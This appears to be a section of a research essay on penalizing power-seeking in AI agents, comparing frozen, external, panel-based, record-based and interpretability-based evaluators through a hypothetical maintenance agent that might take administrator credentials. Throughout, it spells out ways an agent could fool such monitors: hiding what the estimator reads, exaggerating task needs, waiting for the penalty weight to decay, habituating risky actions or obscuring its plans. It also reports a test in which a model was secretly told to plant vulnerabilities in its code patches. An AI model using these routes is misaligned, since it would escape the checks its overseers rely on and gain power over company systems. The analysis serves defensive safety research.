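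### Inaction and harmless novelty

Doing nothing has a penalty of zero in every model, so extra caution can lower the score of every other action. Overman and Bayati prove that a high enough weight on their version of the penalty makes the agent always choose the baseline action. Agents with cost limits can fail in a similar way. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several competing methods often kept costs down by staying somewhere safe instead of finishing the task. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

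Adding networks can make the maximum a more cautious estimate without making any single network's estimate more accurate. If each scaled estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.15, the highest of five is too high by about 0.17 on average, and the highest of 100 by about 0.38. An error of 0.38 would lower the ordinary job's score from 0.55 to 0.17.

Caution also discourages harmless new actions. Suppose the maintenance agent gets a new tool for installing updates, with a reward of 0.7 and a true PENALTY of 0.1. Its true score is 0.65, which beats the ordinary job. But the tool is unfamiliar, and the five networks estimate PENALTY at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. If the agent uses the highest estimate, it scores the tool at −0.05 and never uses it. Someone else then has to supply the data that would correct the networks, for example by using the tool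 while the agent observes. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the overestimate shrank as the agent gathered data near its usual behavior, but that wouldn't help with a tool it never uses.

### Reasons to seek or avoid uncertainty

A cautious penalty is larger when the agent is uncertain, so the agent benefits from reducing its uncertainty. Suppose again that the scaled penalty for the credentials is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.75. The agent can't expect an honest test of which value is correct to change the average penalty, but it can expect the test to lower a worst-case penalty from 0.75 to an average of 0.475.

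An agent with a cautious power penalty has a reason to become more certain about its own abilities. This is useful if it tests them by reading the documentation or asking an administrator, but it is a problem if the easiest test is to log in and look around. The knowledge it gains can also be a form of power. Heitzig and Potham deliberately build a similar incentive into their robot, but for people's power. Their measure favors reliable outcomes, so the robot has a reason to reduce people's uncertainty.

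The agent could also benefit from making the networks agree on a wrong estimate, for instance by keeping unusual records out of their training data. *BCPPO* blocks one direct way to do this by preventing the policy's training signal from changing the cost networks, but the agent's behavior still affects the data.

Some exploration methods create the opposite incentive. Wendl and colleagues' agent plans with a bonus for visiting states its model is unsure about, because it learns the most from those states. The agent is still cautious about uncertainty when it estimates costs, and the fallback policy limits the risk in their setting. A similar bonus would give the maintenance agent a reason to look into unfamiliar accounts and servers, which are likely places to find new sources of power.

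### Estimates with the same blind spot

An ensemble is cautious only where its members disagree. In the earlier search example, each plan for getting administrator access had about a 2% chance of appearing to beat the ordinary job. If the agent uses the highest of five power estimates with independent errors, a plan appears better only if all five are too low, and the chance falls to about six in a billion. If the five networks make identical errors, the chance is still about 2%.

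Real ensembles lie somewhere in between. The networks in Wu and colleagues' ensemble had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their initial weights. In one task, where costs were rare, even the ensemble's upper estimate didn't overestimate the true cost early in training. Administrator logins would probably be rare in the maintenance agent's records too.

Some methods don't rely on disagreement among networks. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic raises the estimated risk of actions that the agent favors but that are missing from its records, and Ma and colleagues' gridworld method counts how often the agent has tried each action. Either method could raise the penalty for credentials that every network wrongly rates as harmless. Gao and colleagues' method corrects underestimates by storing the regions where costs were high and adding an extra cost there. This helps only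 with dangers the agent has already encountered.

If the agent has already opened thousands of log files without finding a password, none of these methods would add much to the penalty for opening another.

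## Frozen and external evaluators

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues kept the auxiliary Q-network fixed for the final 3.9 million training steps, while the agent learned its task, so the agent's actions during that time could not change how the network scored an action. A power estimator fixed in this way is a frozen evaluator. Designers can go further and use an external evaluator, a separate model or procedure that measures power and needn't share parameters or training data with the agent.

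### What freezing misses

Freezing the estimator stops the agent from skewing its training with misleading records, and stops training from lowering the penalty by adjusting the estimator. But the agent still controls much of what the estimator reads. If the maintenance agent's estimator worked from the agent's screen, as the SafeLife evaluation worked from the game screen, the agent could lower the estimate by keeping the administrator window closed.

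A frozen estimator also can't account for anything the agent learns later. Suppose that at the freeze, the maintenance agent knows only a few simple administrator commands. Taking the credentials would raise each of its four auxiliary values by 0.1, so the correct PENALTY is 0.4, and the estimator computes exactly that. The credentials score 0.80 and the ordinary job scores 0.55, so by the formula the agent should take the credentials.

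Over the next year, the agent learns to write administrator scripts, and the values it could attain with the credentials rise steadily to 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The true PENALTY is then 1.5, but the frozen estimate is still 0.4. By the formula, the agent should have switched to the ordinary job after about five and a half months, when the true PENALTY passed 0.9.

The SafeLife experiments did little to test for this failure. The researchers tested most agents on the levels they had trained on. In append-spawn, the agents moved from static levels to levels with random cell growth partway through training, but the encoder and the auxiliary network had trained on both kinds. The agent also had the same few actions throughout. The good results are therefore weak evidence about how quickly a frozen evaluator would become outdated in a company's network.

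The evaluator in SafeLife also measured the abilities of a different agent. Turner and colleagues trained an auxiliary policy for 1 million steps, took the Q-function from it, and then started a new agent on the task. That Q-function was good enough to detect damage to cell patterns, but a novice's Q-function would be a poor guide to what an expert could do with an administrator account.

Designers can reduce staleness by retraining the estimator from time to time and freezing it again. Turner and colleagues suggest that later versions could train the auxiliary values and the penalized policy at the same time, since training them separately may be inefficient. But retraining on the agent's own records lets the agent's behavior affect the next estimator, so designers have to balance keeping the estimator current against limiting the agent's influence on it.

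They could ease this trade-off by retraining the estimator on tests of copies of the agent and comparing the old and new versions on the same list of decisions. If the new version gives a much lower penalty for taking credentials, somebody should find out why before using it.

A planner can still search for mistakes in a frozen power estimator, so the estimator could fail under heavy optimization, as fixed reward models do.

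### A critic with its own training

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that other models could apply the penalty and could also predict, before an agent starts a task, what kinds of power the task requires and how much.

Such a prediction would let designers penalize only the excess over the predicted amount. Suppose the critic predicts that the maintenance agent's ordinary job needs a PENALTY of 0.1 and subtracts this allowance. The ordinary job then scores the full 0.60, and taking the credentials scores 0.30. For an emergency repair that needs administrator access, the allowance would be 1.5, and the agent could take the credentials without a penalty, whereas plain AUP would penalize it.

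The allowance also gives the agent something new to influence. If the critic relies on the agent's description of the job, the agent benefits from making the job sound harder. Any allowance above 0.7, which is less than half the true change, would lead the agent to take the credentials for routine work.

A separate critic has to learn what this particular agent could do. If it learns by pursuing the auxiliary goals itself, it will underestimate an agent with better skills. If it learns from the agent's ordinary work, it will see few attempts at those goals. Records of copies of the agent pursuing the auxiliary goals would be the best training data, but the critic would need new records whenever the agent improved.

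An external critic can also use measures that the agent doesn't need. The AI researcher Koen Holtman argued for such measures in an online exchange with Turner. While working on how to keep agents correctable, Holtman had defined a safety property about control over an agent's future reward function. Someone with that control has power over the agent, and indirectly over its resources. To define the property, Holtman had to add parts to the mathematical model that the agent's reward function didn't need. Holtman argued by analogy that people who want to understand power among several parties may need metrics that appear in none of those parties' reward functions or reasoning.

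Turner thought the simplest workable design wouldn't have to account for other agents' power as long as it kept the AI from gaining much for itself, but some gains are hard to detect without considering other people. Suppose fifty colleagues can revoke the maintenance agent's account, and the agent arranges things so that only one can. If the agent never expected anyone to revoke the account, its attainable values don't change, and AUP's penalty is zero. A critic that counts the people who can revoke the account would detect the drop from fifty to one. This count is crude, though, because the agent could leave all fifty names on the list and make sure none of them notices what it does.

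### A panel of other models

Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), which Overman and Bayati published in May 2026, applies AUP's difference to scores from other models. The agent proposes a few actions and gives each a utility U, which measures how good the action is for its task. One of the candidates is a cautious baseline action, *a*₀. Each of N overseers then scores every candidate, and the penalty adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline:

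$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

Here *q_i* is the score from overseer *i*, which could be a small language model, a simple safety check or an AUP Q-function. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ.

Fixed-weight AUP leaves designers to guess λ. CCO adjusts it after every decision. Somebody reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the action did harm, and the system updates the weight:

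$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

The designers choose the target loss rate α and the step size η. With a target of 5% and η set to 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one harmful one, and λ holds steady when one action in 20 does harm. CCO doesn't need SCALE because λ adapts to the size of the scores.

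Overman and Bayati prove that after decisions 0 to *t*, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the system always chooses the baseline. The proof is short. The updates add up, so the average loss exceeds α only to the extent that λ has risen since the start. But λ can't rise far beyond λ̄, because from there on the system chooses the baseline, which causes no loss, and λ falls. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/(*t* + 1). That adds 3.7 percentage points to the target after 300 decisions and 1 point after 1,100.

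The theorem holds for any situations, even ones an adversary picks. It assumes that the baseline is harmless, that somebody observes each loss correctly, and that every other action gets a penalty above zero. If the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no λ is large enough to rule it out.

### How errors by the overseers matter

If each overseer's score is within some margin of an ideal score, and the margins add up to σ, the penalty is within 2σ of its ideal value. The same kind of bound holds for errors in AUP's Q-values.

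Suppose ten ideal overseers would each score any harmful action at least 0.2 away from the baseline, so the action's penalty would be at least 2. If no action's utility exceeds the baseline's by more than 0.9, a λ of 0.45 rules out all harmful actions. If each real score can be off by 0.05, the guaranteed penalty falls to 1 and λ has to double to 0.9. If each can be off by 0.1, the guaranteed penalty falls to 0.

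The designers don't need to know the size of these errors, because harmful actions that get past the overseers raise λ. A higher λ also penalizes harmless actions more, so poor overseers mainly reduce how much useful work the agent does.

### The test on software tasks

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real bug reports and feature requests from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. A patch's utility was proportional to the number of steps the model could take to write it. In about half the tasks, they secretly told the model to hide a security vulnerability in its most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was always safe and served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated how clean and safe each patch looked. Each copy saw the patch and four randomly chosen files from the project.

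| Rule | Harmful patches | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harmful rate stayed close to the target, but the gain in useful work was small. With a 5% target, CCO solved 43 tasks, compared with 36 for the baseline, and deployed 15 patches with vulnerabilities.

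The overseers also contributed less than the table suggests. If the designers had ignored them and used the most thorough patch in a randomly chosen eleventh of the tasks and the baseline patch in the rest, on average 5.0% of the patches would have been harmful and 13.5% of the tasks solved. CCO solved two or three more tasks than this random choice would have. The overseers may have added so little partly because the penalty uses an absolute value, so a patch that looks much cleaner than the baseline is penalized as much as one that looks worse by the same amount.

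CCO's ability to adapt is more impressive. In one test, the researchers raised the share of tasks with a secret instruction from 20% to 80% partway through. With a 5% target, 6.1% of CCO's patches were harmful during that stretch, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote whose threshold also adapted. CCO also did better than fixed-λ AUP in a gridworld where the danger rose and fell with the seasons, earning a total reward of 70 compared with AUP's 62 at almost the same rate of harmful steps.

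### Observed losses and unobserved power

CCO controls the observed rate of a loss. In the software test, the researchers knew which patches contained a vulnerability because they had requested the vulnerabilities themselves. If reviewers noticed only half of the vulnerabilities, the controller would hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate was about 10%.

To turn CCO into a power penalty, designers could ask the overseers how much each action would enable the agent to do. They would still need a loss for the controller, but a gain in power often does no visible harm at first. When the maintenance agent finds a password in a log file, nothing breaks, so the controller counts the decision as harmless and lowers λ.

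A patient agent could take advantage of this. With a 5% target and η at 0.3, 200 harmless decisions in a row bring λ from 3 down to 0. The overseers' scores then don't count at the next decision, so the agent could take over the company's servers without a penalty. One harmful action in 201 decisions would still be far below the 5% target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend using it alongside monitoring of individual actions. Designers could also set a minimum for λ, but they would again be choosing a penalty weight without feedback.

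The agent can influence the panel through what it proposes. It could write a patch so that a dangerous line looks routine, or claim a very high utility for the action it prefers. The software test limited inflated utility claims by tying utility to the number of steps. In another of Overman and Bayati's experiments, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text games, the model assigned the utilities itself. Separate calls to the same model also labeled which actions were violations, so any kind of violation it tends to miss could have gone uncounted.

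### Estimating power from recorded behavior

An evaluator can also estimate empowerment from records of what the agent did. Song and colleagues take a recorded step and ask how much the agent's action changed the chance of what the agent later observed:

$$\log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*\mid s)}$$

Here *s*₋ is the situation at the recorded step, written *s* in the formula, and *s*\_\* is the situation a random number of steps later. The denominator is the chance of reaching that later situation from *s*, averaged over the actions the agent tends to take there. Suppose typing a certain password always opens the administrator panel, nothing else does, and the agent types it on a quarter of its visits to the login page. The ratio is then 1 to 0.25, or 4, so typing the password counts as 2 bits of influence.

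With text, nobody can calculate these probabilities by counting, because the same situation can be worded in many ways. Song and colleagues use a language model to convert each observation and action into a list of numbers. They train networks to pick out the real later observation from decoys taken from other records. The networks produce one set of scores from the current observation and the action, and another from the observation alone. Song and colleagues estimate the agent's influence as the average difference between the two sets.

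In small text games where the researchers could also calculate the answer directly, the estimates for different states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. The method could be sensitive to wording, however. In a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, rewording the observations cut the average estimate from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, when the calculated figure was 0.295. (Another table in the paper gives a much smaller error for the reworded puzzle, which doesn't fit these averages.)

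Song and colleagues also compared empowerment with task performance for four language models on copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shop, there was almost none, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was a modest 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of the simpler measures, which was based on how widely an agent's visits were spread. In a customer-service test with three models and two domains, the correlation between empowerment and performance was 0.71.

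This is encouraging for comparing agents on one site, but performance is only indirect evidence about power. Song and colleagues note that their measure leaves out influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it could miss the power a maintenance agent gains by persuading others.

A more basic problem with using the measure as a penalty is that it depends on how the agent's behavior varies, so an action the agent always takes has no measured influence. If the maintenance agent types the password on every visit to the login page, the numerator and denominator are both 1, and the influence is 0 bits. The agent could therefore avoid the penalty by taking the credentials every time. A maximum over possible behaviors wouldn't have this flaw, but records of the agent's usual behavior don't contain enough information to calculate it.

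Song and colleagues propose their method mainly for evaluating agents and screening their behavior. These uses seem more promising than a penalty, because the agent doesn't train against the estimate. A sudden rise in the estimate could prompt a person to look at what the agent just did.

Asking a language model for the same estimate may be simpler, but the result can be inaccurate. When Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and statistics from the text games, its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high. The prompt may explain part of the error, because it asked for a score from 0 to 10 when the calculated values were fractions of a bit. Designers could adjust λ to correct for a constant factor, but they would first have to establish that the factor was constant.

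### A predictor without goals

An evaluator that is an agent might have its own reasons to misreport power. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI that would predict and explain without pursuing goals in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions using those theories. Both keep track of uncertainty, so the system wouldn't have to settle on one theory when several fit. Bengio and colleagues suggest the system could act as a guardrail for AI agents by predicting whether a proposed action would do harm.

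To compute a power penalty, designers could ask the predictor two questions about each auxiliary goal: how likely the maintenance agent would be to attain it if it had the credentials and tried, and how likely if it had first done nothing and then tried. The differences between these probabilities could replace the differences between Q-values in AUP. The predictor could also use knowledge that the agent lacks, such as a published report of what a type of account allows people to do. If several theories fit the evidence, designers could compute the penalty under each and use one of the higher values.

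A low penalty would not benefit such a predictor, but its predictions could still be wrong. The agent affects the predictor's evidence, and perhaps also how people describe the agent's plans in their questions. A predictor trained before the company installed a new tool would have no information about that tool. A planner could also search for plans whose effects the predictor underestimates, as it could with any fixed estimator. If the predictor wrongly rated some credentials as dangerous, the agent would never get them, so that mistake would go untested.

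The proposal is a research plan and doesn't test a power evaluator. Its safety depends on training a very capable predictor that has no goals, which is harder than telling a language model to act only as a predictor. A current language model may have learned to please its grader during reinforcement learning, and using it as the evaluator wouldn't remove that tendency.

### Independence and knowledge

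The five kinds of evaluator differ in what they can draw on and in what the agent can still affect.

| Evaluator | Main source of information | What the agent can influence | How it goes stale | Main way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | What the agent had learned by the freeze | Inputs | The agent gains skills or tools | Search for its fixed errors |
| Separate critic | Its own training records | Inputs, and any records the agent supplies | The agent outgrows those records | Exaggerate what a task needs |
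| Panel of models | General knowledge and a partial view of the action | Proposals and stated utilities | The agent outgrows the overseers | Hide gains, or wait for λ to fall |
| Estimate from records | The agent's past behavior | The records | New behavior isn't in them yet | Make a risky action a habit |
| Predictor without goals | Theories that fit wide-ranging data | Evidence and descriptions of plans | Its data are out of date | Search for plans it misjudges |

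An independent evaluator can be useful even if it is less accurate than the agent. In the earlier search example, the agent's estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 0.15, and there was a 90% chance that at least one of 100 plans for getting administrator access would appear to beat the ordinary job. Suppose an external evaluator makes errors twice as large. On its own, it would almost certainly give at least one plan an estimate low enough to make it appear to beat the ordinary job. But if the designers use the higher of the two estimates for each plan, both have to be that low for the same plan. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening for at least one plan is about 30%.

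Taking the higher estimate would also overstate the ordinary job's penalty, by about 0.13 on average if both estimates were equally noisy. The protection depends on the estimates' errors being independent. In Overman and Bayati's tests, the overseers and the agent came from the same company's model family. Such models probably share some blind spots, and copies of one overseer share even more.

An evaluator that knows less than the agent is least reliable when an action's importance depends on a detail the evaluator hasn't seen. In the software test, each overseer saw four randomly chosen files. If a project has 400 files and only one explains why a change is dangerous, a single overseer has a 1% chance of seeing that file, and a panel of ten has just under a 10% chance. An agent that had read the whole project could know exactly what the change would let it do.

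### Reading the agent's internal model

A hybrid evaluator would use the agent's knowledge without relying on the agent's own estimate of its power. Suppose the maintenance agent has worked out that an old backup account still has administrator rights. An outside evaluator without this information would rate logging in to the account as harmless. But if a tool could detect from activity in the agent's neural network that the agent expects to gain administrator access by logging in, the evaluator could include that access in its calculation.

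Some developers are already working on similar monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has shifted from trying to explain them fully to more immediate safety work. One reason is that people may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An evaluator that relies on an agent's written plans could therefore miss more problems as agents improve.

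Lindsey argues that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy "white-box" monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activations. That is a reason to develop such tools, but it doesn't show that they are reliable enough to set a penalty. The team has also put significant effort into investigating misbehavior after the fact, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

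A power evaluator might need to detect only a few things, such as whether the agent expects to have administrator access or to survive a shutdown. It wouldn't need a complete account of how the agent works. Designers could test the evaluator by giving copies of the agent different levels of access and checking whether the readings match. They would have to repeat the test after retraining the agent, because it might then represent the same expectation differently.

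The readings would still miss any ability that the agent doesn't represent. Before it opens the log file, the agent doesn't expect to find a password there, so the readings wouldn't show that it could get one. An evaluator would have to combine the readings with outside information, such as a list of what each account is allowed to do.

Using the readings to compute the penalty could also make them less reliable. Training would favor any internal change that lowered the readings, including one that made the agent's plans harder to detect without changing them. Designers could avoid this by using the readings only to alert people. If the external evaluator rated the backup account as harmless but the readings suggested that the agent expected administrator access, an operator could block the login and check the account's permissions.
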